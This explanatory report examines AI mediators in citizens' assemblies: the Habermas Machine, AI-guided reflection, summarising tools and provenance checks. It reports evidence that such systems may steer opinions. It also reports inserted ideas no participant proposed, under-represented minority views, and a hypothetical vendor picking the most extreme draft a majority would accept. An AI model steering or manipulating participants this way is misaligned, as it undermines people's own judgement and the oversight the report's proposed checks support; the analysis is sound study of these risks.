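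Jorim Theuns, one of the paper's four authors, is co-founder and chief executive of Dembrane, a company that sells a deliberation tool, and the paper discloses this. It criticises organisers who give transcripts to a language model and present the result to the group as "what you said". It then uses Dembrane's products as examples of good practice, including the facilitator-checked summaries at the assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette. A summary that members only receive does differ from one that they go on to revise, but Theuns helped to make this distinction, and it favours his own company's product.

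Palomo Hernández reaches a similar conclusion from political theory. By his count, participants contribute to the Habermas Machine's process only four times, and always alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who disagrees. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where management splits a complex process into simple tasks to cut costs.

His main objection is that the Habermas Machine takes the opinions people bring and searches for the text that will best satisfy them, while deliberation is supposed to let people work out what their preferences should be by giving reasons in public and hearing other people's. If he is right, discussion among participants is more than a safeguard, because without it the process isn't deliberation.

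The criticism fits the 2024 experiments well, but it applies less to an assembly whose members argue for several weekends and use such a system only to draft one text. It is also a claim about what makes a decision legitimate, and it gives no reason to expect that people who have talked to one another will be harder to steer. Only experiments can show whether they are.

### AI first, then people

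Some designs reverse the usual order by having each participant answer an AI's questions in private before people talk to one another without it. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud proposed a tool of this kind, the AI Reflector, in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). One part of the tool asks questions that help a person work out what they think. The other synthesizes many people's reflections, so it needs the same safeguards as any other drafting system.

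Assembly members in Japan already use a similar tool, an app called Cartographer from the developer Plural Reality. After hearing and questioning an expert, each member uses it to set out what they think and what they do not yet understand. The people at each table then look at the results together on a large screen before they start talking. Chwalisz and colleagues see this as a way to stop the most confident people from dominating. But the discussion then starts from text that an AI helped to produce, which the first design is meant to avoid.

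Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, acknowledges that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can shape what people think even if nobody intends it, and that being open about how the system works does not remove the effect. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience design), meaning that the system composes a coherent opinion and presents it to the person as if it were their own.

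Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the questioning part of the AI Reflector on 1,173 people in the United States. Participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition. They then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities: talking to an AI instructed to stay neutral and ask questions, answering similar questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. Finally, they discussed the policy by text chat in groups of three, with no AI present.

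The groups that had reflected with the AI had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations above the video groups and 0.27 above the groups that had reflected in writing. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the outset. The scores measure qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The language model that had asked the reflection questions also assigned the scores, so they might favour the kind of reasoning its questions encourage. The researchers checked the scores against a different model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and report high agreement.

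For steering, the more useful results concern opinions, which participants gave on a 7-point scale before the activity, after it and after the discussion.

| Measure | AI-guided reflection | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 128 | 132 | 131 |
| Participants who changed their answer before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Participants who switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
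| Average movement before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during the discussion (points) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People changed their opinions earlier with the AI, but by the same amount overall. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. The direction of change did not differ between the conditions either. This matters because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions, so equal totals alone would not rule out steering.

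There is not enough evidence to conclude that the human discussion corrected whatever the AI had done. People in the AI condition moved 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 points during it. These add up to more than their overall movement of 0.73, so some of them must have moved back. But the video groups had a milder version of the same pattern (0.24 and 0.70, against 0.79 overall), and ordinary wavering between questionnaires would produce it. The AI also had no proposal to promote, so there may have been little to correct.

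Asking people to write down their own view first is the simplest version of the first design, but groups that did so had no better discussions than groups that watched a video. Their members also went into the discussion with slightly more extreme views, by 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers did not adjust this result for the number of comparisons they made.

In a study of citizens' juries cited by Li and colleagues, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. If assemblies work the same way, an organiser who bars the AI from the discussion but lets it simplify the briefing materials is still using it at the stage where opinions change most.

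### Returning to the group in Camden

A trial in the London borough of Camden also combines private input with group discussion, over a longer period. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first stages of Waves, a €1 million project that the British think tank Demos runs with two local councils and other partners. It has four phases:

1. More than 1,200 residents answered an online question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care.
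2. A randomly selected group of 41 residents, chosen to reflect the borough's population, took those priorities into three online sessions.
3. Residents across the borough respond to the group's ideas.
4. The group meets again to make sense of the responses and reach its conclusions.

The order resembles the second design, since people talk to one another in the last step, after the wider input has come in. The trial has no comparison group that works in a different order, so it cannot show whether finishing this way changes the conclusions.

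Its second phase is more informative about a practical obstacle, the need for facilitators in human-only discussion. Trained facilitators led part of the sessions. In other parts, participants ran their own small groups on an audio platform that prompted anyone who had not spoken. Some groups were silent at first but improved with practice, and in each session 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. But one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently from nerves, and several found discussions of 10 to 15 minutes too long.

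Demos considers it an open question whether groups can do without human facilitators, which is fair for a trial with 41 people and no random assignment. The percentages are also participants' own ratings, which in the charity study did not match how evenly people took part. Organisers who want a human-only phase but can't pay for facilitators therefore have to choose between leaving the groups alone, which may lead quieter members to drop out of the conversation, and adding automatic prompts, which gives a small part of the moderating back to software.

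### Does forming a view first protect people?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned groups to deliberate without the AI before it contributes, after it contributes or throughout, and then compared their decisions. The study by Li and colleagues comes closest, but people in all three of its conditions talked without an AI, and the AI was never used after the discussion.

Two experiments already described show that recording a private opinion first does not stop people from changing it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote down their views before they saw any AI text, and their opinions still converged. Participants in the charity study by Parisi and colleagues set a private allocation before each discussion, and the facilitators still appear to have shifted the result. Neither experiment had the group talk before the AI joined in. People may hold a position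 more firmly after defending it to others than after only typing it into a form, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

The charity study provides little clear evidence on the second design, although some groups had their round without a facilitator first and others had it later. If the AI's influence lasted, groups should behave differently in that round when they had already met a facilitator. Their average consensus score after discussion was 77.3 when the round came first, 82.1 when it came second and 82.6 when it came third. The rise could reflect practice or habits picked up from the facilitators. It could also be chance, because each figure has a standard error of more than 3 points. Groups with the summarising facilitator also improved over the rounds, but those with the problem-spotting facilitator did not.

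These data would be a poor test of carry-over in any case. Each round involved three new charities, so a number the facilitator repeated in one round had no bearing on the next. The results for individual charities also pool all three rounds. But in an assembly, members might read an AI summary on Saturday and discuss the same question without the AI on Sunday, while still remembering Saturday's wording.

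Research on individuals gives more direct evidence about order. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number, the anchor, either before or after some background information. Scores ran from 0, for an estimate equal to the anchor, to 1, for an estimate as far from the anchor as the true value. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the information, so the later anchor influenced estimates less. The stated effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, but the published averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the direction is more reliable than the size. This supports the first design, although the anchors were numbers rather than AI summaries of a discussion.

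Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's may weaken its influence, but that influence can still be strong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.51, so they gave the AI's figure about as much weight as their own. They moved towards it whether it was better or worse than theirs. The effect seemed to grow under time pressure, which is a concern for assemblies that leave the final draft to the last afternoon. These findings may not fully apply to assemblies, because the pathologists revised a number alone, while an assembly revises a policy as a group whose members can object.

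AI advice can also make people less willing to withhold judgement. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, though it made them more willing to overrule the advice. An assembly may have good reason to conclude that it isn't ready to recommend anything, and members who are shown an AI draft may be less likely to consider that option. The experiments compared advice with no advice, so they don't establish whether people would stay willing to say they don't know if they discussed the question first.

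A human-only phase may work less well after the AI than before it. Chwalisz and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. It is unknown whether this applies to a group that has just read an AI summary. If it does, members who set the AI aside for the final discussion may exercise their own judgement less well because they have just relied on the AI's.

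## Do summaries built on participants' own words prevent distortion?

An assembly that keeps AI out of its discussions may still use it to summarise what people said. The summary can include a view that nobody expressed, cut a remark short so that its meaning changes, or give one side too much room while containing nothing false. Requiring summaries to rest on participants' own words protects well against invented content but much less against imbalance, which is the fault that researchers have measured in AI summaries of public opinion.

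### What AI summaries leave out

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to test such summaries. They asked ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, health insurance and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions on each from people in the United States. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each judge first wrote their own opinion, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

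The researchers used these judgements to train a small language model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1, where a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the original five-point scale. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the weakest model to 0.62 for the best, or about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5.

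Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who answered yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08, or nearly two-thirds of a point out of five, on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. It was about 0.02, or a sixth of a point, on how AI had changed people's lives. Zhu and colleagues attribute the wider gap on tariffs to there being fewer minority opinions, which made them easier to overlook.

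Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because a summary that covers each view in proportion to its support will give less space to a rare one. The models were also told only to write an overall summary, with no mention of minority views, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The scores are predictions, and those for how well a summary represents someone correlate at about 0.5 with people's real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions this imprecise tend to cluster around the average, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one, unless the scoring model favours common opinions. The direction of the result, which was the same for all 18 models, is more reliable than its size.

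General-purpose language models were worse judges, and their ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with human ratings. An organiser who asks a second AI whether the first one's summary is fair should not rely heavily on the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also list sensitivity to the order of the opinions among their findings, but their results sections report no such effect. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nonetheless cites the study as having demonstrated the effect. Order sensitivity would matter in an assembly, where the table whose notes came first might gain an advantage. Organisers can test for it by running the same notes through the mediator in several shuffled orders and comparing the summaries.

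### Checking quotations against the transcript

The simplest way to ground a summary is to quote people and check the quotations. Software searches the transcript for every passage in quotation marks and flags any it cannot find. The check needs no AI and costs almost nothing to run. If the transcript labels speakers, the same search can confirm who said each passage.

An exact match proves only that the words are in the transcript. If speech recognition software transcribes a member's "can't" as "can", the quotation will match the transcript but misstate what the member said. Where facilitators took notes by hand, the check compares the summary with the facilitators' version of what people said.

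An accurate quotation can also mislead if it is cut short. Suppose a member says, "I'd support the bus lane if the buses ran all night, but otherwise it's a waste of money." A summary that quotes only "I'd support the bus lane" would pass a search of the transcript. Showing each quotation with its surrounding text would let readers see what was left out.

### Linking each claim to its sources

Most of a summary is in the mediator's own words. A sentence such as "most members worried about noise" may influence the vote more than any quoted remark, but checking the quotations would not test it. A stricter rule requires the mediator to link every claim to the contributions it came from, so that readers can check the claim themselves.

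Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures for links of this kind. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. If a summary makes ten claims and the linked contributions fully support eight, its recall is 80%. If it has 12 links and nine support their claims, its precision is 75%. Organisers need both, because a summary with a few good links and many unsupported claims would have high precision but low recall.

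AI systems often get links wrong in other settings. EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news. A mediator that works from a fixed set of notes has an easier task than an assistant that searches the web, so its error rate may well be lower. Somebody still has to open the links and check them, because a reader who sees a link may assume that someone has already checked it.

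Linking each clause of a summary to participants' own words is especially useful for exposing ideas that came from the mediator. In the Habermas Machine session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the five participants had suggested. Links would have shown that this clause had no source. Organisers could then have deleted it, or labelled it as the mediator's suggestion and let the group decide whether to adopt it.

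The same rule can apply to a deliberative poll, although a poll produces no group statement. If an AI merges the small groups' questions for the expert panel, each merged question can link to the originals so that the groups can see whether theirs were kept.

### Tools already in use

Two tools for large public consultations let readers trace at least part of a summary back to what people said.

*Talk to the City*, an open-source project led by Bruno Marnette at the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, uses language models to extract the main arguments from a body of comments. It then groups similar arguments into clusters and subclusters on a map, where readers can explore the subclusters that interest them. Because extraction comes first, any argument the model misses or misreads will be missing or wrong on the map. No accuracy figures for the extraction step appear to be public.

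Sensemaker is a toolkit from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of such tools, records that Jigsaw applied its methods to a large online conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the software sorts people's statements into topics and subtopics and writes a report. Citations in the passages on common ground and differences of opinion let readers see the statements behind each point and how many people voted for and against them.

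The documentation describes no such citations for the overview, which is probably the part most people read. The software writes the overview from other summaries, including a hidden summary of each main topic. An error in one of these hidden summaries could reach the overview, and readers would have no direct way to trace it. For an assembly, it would be safer to put the citations in the overview first.

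Jigsaw's staff have checked the output for invented content, by hand and with automated raters. Their documentation, which describes the tools as still in beta, gives no results but says the team hopes to publish some later. It does report that repeated runs put a statement in the same topic or topics about 90% of the time. That figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake on every run. Variation between runs can also change the overview, because its themes come from the five subtopics with the most statements. When two subtopics are close in size, one may appear in one run and drop out in the next.

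### Removing a source to see whether it mattered

A link shows that a clause resembles a contribution, but the clause might have read the same without it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a provenance pipeline that would also test whether the source made a difference. It has five stages:

1. Software splits the draft into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
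2. A language model scores how closely each clause matches each contribution.
3. The system removes likely sources and writes the clause again, to see how much it changes. Zaghouani calls this knockout regeneration.
4. The system records cases in which one participant explicitly referred to another's point.
5. The system combines the evidence from similarity and from removal into a confidence score, which organisers calibrate against examples that people have labelled by hand.

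Suppose a draft reads "members want the bus lane to close at night because of noise", and contribution 47 is a complaint about noise. The system deletes contribution 47 and has the model rewrite the clause. If the new version no longer mentions noise, the contribution influenced the original clause.

A reader could then query the record to see why a clause is there, and might learn, for example, that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it. A participant could also check what their own contribution influenced. This second query helps detect omissions, because it starts from what people said and can reveal that a contribution had no effect on the text.

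The removal test has two weaknesses. If ten people complained about noise, deleting any one complaint would probably change nothing, so each would appear to have had no influence. The system would have to delete all ten together. Language models also vary their wording from run to run, so the system would have to regenerate the clause several times, with and without the source, to separate the effect of the deletion from random variation.

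Zaghouani's estimates suggest that cost would not stop an assembly from using removal tests, which would add 50% to 60% to the cost of provenance based on similarity alone.

| Estimate | 500 participants | 5,000 participants | 50,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based provenance | 10 minutes | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Removal tests | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Review by facilitators | 30 minutes | 4 hours | More than 24 hours |
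| Fees for AI models, whole process | $8 | $80 | $800 |

At the smallest scale, the three steps would take just under an hour, which an assembly could fit into a long lunch break. Human review takes longer than any of the computing. Zaghouani advises against having an AI do the review, citing a study with 2,000 expert evaluations in which AI judges consistently overrated other models' answers to mental health questions.

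Zaghouani presents "a framework rather than implementation results". The times and costs are estimates, and the system has not yet been shown to trace a clause correctly. The thresholds are also provisional. The pipeline would flag a group of similar contributions as under-represented if no clause reached a similarity of 0.7 with it, but Zaghouani notes that this figure needs calibrating against people's own judgements of fair representation.

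### Six true quotations and the wrong balance

Suppose 40 people each make one contribution about a bus lane, with 28 supporting it and 12 (30%) opposing it. The mediator's summary quotes six of them word for word, and only one of the six (17%) opposes the lane. Nothing in the summary is false, but a reader who relied on the quotations would think opposition was little more than half as common as it is.

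This summary would pass a check of its quotations and links, and it would probably also do well on Zaghouani's coverage score. To calculate that score, software groups the contributions into clusters and, for each cluster, finds the clause in the summary that best matches any contribution in it. One accurate quotation from an opponent is a near-perfect match, so the opponents' cluster would score close to the maximum whether it had 12 members or two.

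Zaghouani also proposes an erasure score, which adds a penalty for each important criticism that the summary leaves out. It could catch the problem only if someone had already flagged those criticisms as important. Both scores depend on similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to which side someone took. "The lane will help shops" and "the lane will hurt shops" differ by one word, and software may rate them as similar.

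One lopsided summary is weak evidence of a biased mediator. If the mediator chose six of the 40 people at random, it would quote one opponent or none about 41% of the time. A pattern across many summaries is stronger evidence. If 15 tables each had this same split and their summaries quoted 15 opponents among 90 people, random choice would be a very unlikely explanation. It would produce 27 opponents on average, and 15 or fewer well under 1% of the time. Organisers who keep the summaries from every table can do this calculation in a spreadsheet.

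Printing a count beside the quotations, such as "12 of 40 people opposed the bus lane," keeps an individual summary from misrepresenting how many people hold each view. The quotations then don't need to be in proportion, so the summary can give the best arguments on each side equal space. This suits an assembly better than allotting space by headcount.

Organisers who count viewpoints should count people rather than objections, because three talkative members can produce 12 objections between them. They also need a category for conditional support, or the member who would agree only if buses ran all night will be counted as simply for or against. If the mediator does the sorting, its errors will affect the count. If it filed three of the 12 opponents as supporters, the summary would show 23% opposition, a figure that looks precise but is too low.

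Organisers can avoid that last problem by asking members to mark their own position on a short form before they see any summary. Deliberative polls already do this with their first questionnaire, which records everyone's private view. Sensemaker similarly uses participants' votes on one another's statements to pick examples of agreement and disagreement, so the language model does not choose which ones to show. It ignores statements with fewer than 20 votes, to avoid reading too much into small numbers. An assembly that copied this rule would have to make sure that enough members voted on every statement, including late statements and those from small groups.

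The numbers must also describe viewpoints, not only topics. Sensemaker's overview might label a topic "Arts and Culture (17%)", meaning that 17% of statements concerned the arts, but a hurried reader could easily think that 17% of people want more arts funding. Zhu and colleagues instructed their models to express any statistics as percentages. A percentage that a language model writes after reading many comments may be only an impression, so organisers should calculate it with ordinary software.

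### When participants' real words do the steering

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators in their charity experiment shifted allocations by restating unusual proposals that participants had really made. If so, a mediator could steer a group even if its summaries were perfectly grounded in what participants said. A quotation check would not catch this, since the numbers the facilitator repeated would be genuine.

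Linking summaries to their sources might not help either. The participants had all read the original proposal in the same chat a minute or two earlier, so they could see that it came from one person, and which person. If the facilitator's repetition influenced them anyway, a link to the source would have given them no new information. In an assembly, where members have not heard what the other tables said, a note that an idea came from one person at table 6 would be more informative.

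The evidence for this explanation is weak, but organisers can easily guard against the possibility by counting how often the mediator repeats each participant's proposal. A count would reveal that the mediator had restated one person's figure four times and another's not at all, which an accuracy check would miss. Organisers could also tell the mediator to restate every proposal once, or to restate none. Nobody appears to have tested whether either rule reduces the effect.

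### What the record reveals about participants

The more precisely a summary cites its sources, the more it reveals about the people who supplied them. Removing names does not always help, because a quotation that begins "as the only doctor in the village" identifies the speaker to everyone who lives there. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly, especially on sensitive subjects. If so, the people with the most to lose from being recognised would say less, and even an accurate record of the discussion would under-represent them in a way no AI summary could correct.

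Zaghouani suggests several protections, each of which weakens the check. One is tiered consent, in which participants choose who may see the link between a clause and their words. An assembly could show the full links to its own members, who heard much of the discussion anyway, and publish only paraphrases and counts. But the public would then have to trust the paraphrases, because they couldn't check reworded quotations by searching for the exact words.

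Organisers can also delete the detailed records after the deliberation. This limits leaks and misuse, but if a member later complains that the summary misrepresented her, the organisers will no longer have those records to check it against.

For published statistics, Zaghouani recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to a figure so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in it. This works well for large groups and poorly for small ones. At a plausible privacy parameter of 0.5, the noise is typically about three people in either direction. That hardly matters in a consultation of 5,000, but in the bus lane example the 12 opponents might appear as 9 or 15, so their published share could range from about 23% to 38%. Noise added to protect opponents could therefore distort their share by 7 or 8 points, a little over half the error in the lopsided quotations.

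Participants' privacy needs more protection in a deliberative poll because they answer the questionnaires in private. If organisers linked those answers to the transcripts, they could calculate exactly how well a summary reflected each side, but they would also have a record of what every participant said in the group and answered in confidence. Aggregate counts from the questionnaires give most of the benefit without linking answers to transcripts.

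## Is it enough that participants can amend or reject the AI's draft?

Accurate quotations and a count of each viewpoint give members a fair picture of what their assembly thinks, but somebody still has to turn that picture into a recommendation. If an AI writes it, the members' last protection is whatever power they have to change or reject the draft.

### Four kinds of control over a draft

In an approval vote, members accept or refuse a finished text. A veto rule sets how many refusals block it. Blocking takes half of the members under simple majority rule, slightly more than a fifth if the text needs 80% support, and a single member under unanimity. With written critiques, members explain what is wrong and the AI then produces a new version. With direct editing, members change the words themselves.

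| Control | What members can do | Who writes the next version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by majority | Accept or refuse the whole text | Nobody; the fallback applies | Members accept a slanted text because the fallback is worse |
| Veto by a minority or one person | Stop a text that most members accept | Nobody; the fallback applies | A few members keep things as they are or extract concessions |
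| Written critique | Explain their objections | The AI | The new version omits or dilutes an objection |
| Direct editing | Add, delete and replace words | Members | Members correct what is on the page and overlook what is missing |

A deliberative poll produces no group statement, so the power to amend or reject drafts matters only for smaller texts, such as the merged questions for the expert panel. Each small group could check the merged version of its question and restore its own wording.

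### What a drafter can get past a veto

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of an agenda-setter, someone who alone decides which proposal people vote on. It explains why a drafter can keep a great deal of influence even when others can reject the draft.

Suppose five assembly members are deciding what share of a city's parking revenue should go to buses. They want 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The drafter's target is 90%. If the assembly recommends nothing, the city will keep spending its current 20%, which is the fallback. Each member votes for the draft or the fallback, whichever is closer to the share they want, and accepts the draft if the two are equally close.

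The median member wants 50%, which is 30 points from the 20% fallback, so she will accept any draft within 30 points of 50%, from 20% to 80%. The drafter therefore writes 80%. The members who want 60% and 70% prefer that to 20% and join her in voting for it, so the draft passes by three votes to two. The outcome is 30 points above what the median member wanted, even though a majority could have rejected it.

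The size of this gap depends on the fallback. If the city already spends 45%, five points below the median member's preference, that member accepts nothing above 55%. When the fallback lies below the median, the highest draft that can win a majority is as far above the median as the fallback is below it. Organisers who cannot guarantee a neutral drafter can therefore limit how far it can move the outcome by choosing a fallback that members find tolerable.

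Letting participants amend the draft freely removes the drafter's advantage. If a majority can change the draft's figure before the final vote, somebody proposes 50% instead of 80%. The members who want 30%, 40% and 50% all prefer 50% to 80%, and no other figure can then win a majority against it.

The table shows the outcome under each rule, including stricter vetoes.

| Rule | Fallback of 20% | Fallback of 45% |
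|---|---|---|
| Majority votes yes or no | 80% | 55% |
| Four of five must approve | 60% | 45% (no increase can pass) |
| All five must approve | 40% | 45% (no increase can pass) |
| Majority can amend, then votes | 50% | 50% |

Stricter vetoes restrain the drafter because they give the deciding vote to someone closer to the fallback, but they do not bring the result to the median. Under unanimity, the member who wants 30% decides, and he accepts nothing above 40%. With a fallback of 45%, either stricter veto blocks every increase, although three of the five members want one. A minority veto thus shifts some of the drafter's power to whoever is happiest with the fallback.

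### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that members disagree along one dimension, vote sincerely and understand the draft. It also assumes that the drafter knows what they want and makes a single final offer.

Most recommendations cover several things at once, such as how much to spend, on which routes and for how long. Majorities can then prefer version A to B, B to C and C to A. If the assembly votes on the versions in pairs, the order decides the result. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order, whether a human chair or software, gains much of the power that the drafter lost through free amendment. If participants rank all the versions on one ballot, nobody can influence the result by setting the order, but when majorities form a cycle, any counting rule still has to override one of them.

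Members who misunderstand a draft lose most of the protection of a veto. If the median member reads a draft that commits 90% as committing 75%, she votes for it, and the drafter's full 90% target passes. Vague wording has the same effect. People may support "a substantial share" even if they would reject every figure the council might later attach to it. Organisers can test for this by asking a few members to explain in their own words what a draft would require.

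A human drafter has to guess how far the median member will go, whereas the Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to find the draft that the group likes best. In the example, that would be 50%, provided the generative model has produced a draft near that figure. If all of its candidates lie between 70% and 90%, then 70% wins the simulated election, and members approve it by three votes to two over the 20% fallback. A slanted pool of candidates would therefore be enough to shift the outcome, even with no fault in the election. A vendor who wanted to steer could go further and select the most extreme draft that a majority would probably accept, though there is no evidence that any vendor has done so.

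The assumption of a single offer favours the drafter. If refusal leads to another draft rather than straight to the fallback, members can turn down 80% and wait for something better. But each extra round takes time, so an organiser who schedules the vote for the final afternoon effectively limits members to a single offer.

### What the critique round changed

The best evidence on written critiques comes from the Habermas Machine experiments, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. At the end of each round, members of 349 groups chose between the winning initial statement and the winning one revised after their critiques. They chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three sets of groups.

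People might prefer a revised text simply because they have just worked on it. To rule this out, the developers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, and the difference held after the developers controlled for statement length.

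Critiques also produced the extra weight for minorities mentioned earlier. The developers placed each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the question, then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statement, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised one.

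The change is modest and uncertain. With a standard error of 0.03, the revised figure could be anywhere between about 0.30 and 0.42. The measure is also crude, because a person's position on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the position they had reported, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision accommodates the objections. Organisers should want this kind of influence, since it comes from participants' own reasons.

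Although the text made concessions to the minority, the majority gained supporters more often. Among the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The experiments did not test a right to reject, because participants said only which of two statements they preferred, not whether they wanted to adopt either. The experiments also had no critique phase for human mediators, so the AI's revisions cannot be compared with a person's.

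An average improvement is also weak evidence that the revision addressed any particular objection, because one critique may transform the text while another has no effect. Organisers could list every critique beside the passage of the revised draft that responds to it and mark those that have no response. This would extend the provenance record from participants' opinions to their objections.

### Why approval proves little

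High approval is weak evidence that the Habermas Machine's drafts are faithful, because it was trained to produce drafts that people endorse. The same is true of any system optimised for approval.

A draft's popularity can overstate how faithfully it reflects people's views. Suppose that approval depends equally on a draft's faithfulness and on how agreeable its wording is, and that these qualities vary independently from draft to draft. The most popular of 16 drafts, the number in each simulated election in the experiments, would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in popularity but only about 1.2 above average in faithfulness. Choosing by popularity does improve faithfulness, but part of the gain in popularity comes from wording alone, and that part grows if people care more about the wording.

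Qualities other than faithfulness can affect approval, as length did in the experiments. Participants ranked and rated longer statements differently from shorter ones, and the AI's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements. The AI kept its advantage in endorsement after the developers controlled for length, so length does not fully explain that advantage.

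Reassuringly, outside raters found no significant difference in how fairly the AI's and the human mediators' statements summarised the opinions. On a scale from disagreement to agreement, 96% of the AI's statements also fell within the range of the group's own opinions. But a statement within that range can still introduce new ideas, as in the session on compulsory voting, where the mediator's own proposal fell between the two sides.

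People may also come to see the AI's text as their own opinion. At the end of two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. They would vote yes whether they had found better words for what they already thought or had moved towards the words in front of them.

The virtual citizens' assembly raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. About forty separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of the questions opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Participants gave the group statements high ratings throughout.

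The developers found no significant link between slant in the statements and changes in opinion. Their estimate for this assembly was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which does not exclude a modest effect. The assembly also had no comparison groups without the AI. The pattern could be explained by good arguments that persuade people everywhere or by a shared mediator, and the participants' approval cannot help distinguish between these explanations.

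In the charity study too, participants liked a facilitator that seems to have shifted their allocations, although each set the final allocation privately and could have ignored the facilitator. A right to reject the AI's draft protects people only from influence they notice and dislike.

### Editing and voting in Snohomish County

Direct editing is common where people write the drafts. In 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, held a citizens' assembly on how its government should use AI. Members wrote their ideas on paper and posted them on classroom walls, and others attached sticky notes with feedback, according to local radio station KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

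Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that members edited the proposals on monitors at their tables before the vote. Barrett and Greene wrote the article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly as an expert, so it is a better source for these details than for judging the assembly. Neither account mentions AI drafting, so the Snohomish assembly shows how amendment rights work among people but not how they work with an AI mediator.

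The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a public discussion of the results. The announcement gives the number of members as 40, apparently the number selected. Barrett and Greene report that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped settle the final recommendations.

In a dispute similar to the parking example, a group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and some members thought the limit should be closer to 5%. If the only alternative had been no limit, a member who wanted 5% would have had good reason to vote for 15%. Editing lets her propose the lower figure and argue for it to the other participants.

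Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote by phone. If all 29 members voted, it needed 24 votes, so any six members could block it. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments received 79%, or 23 of 29 votes, one short of the threshold. Several dozen proposals that won between 50% and 80% went into the final report as having "broad support", KNKX reports.

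An assembly with an AI drafter would do well to send failed drafts to the commissioning body, along with the level of support each received. Members would then have less reason to accept a flawed text for fear of ending up with nothing.

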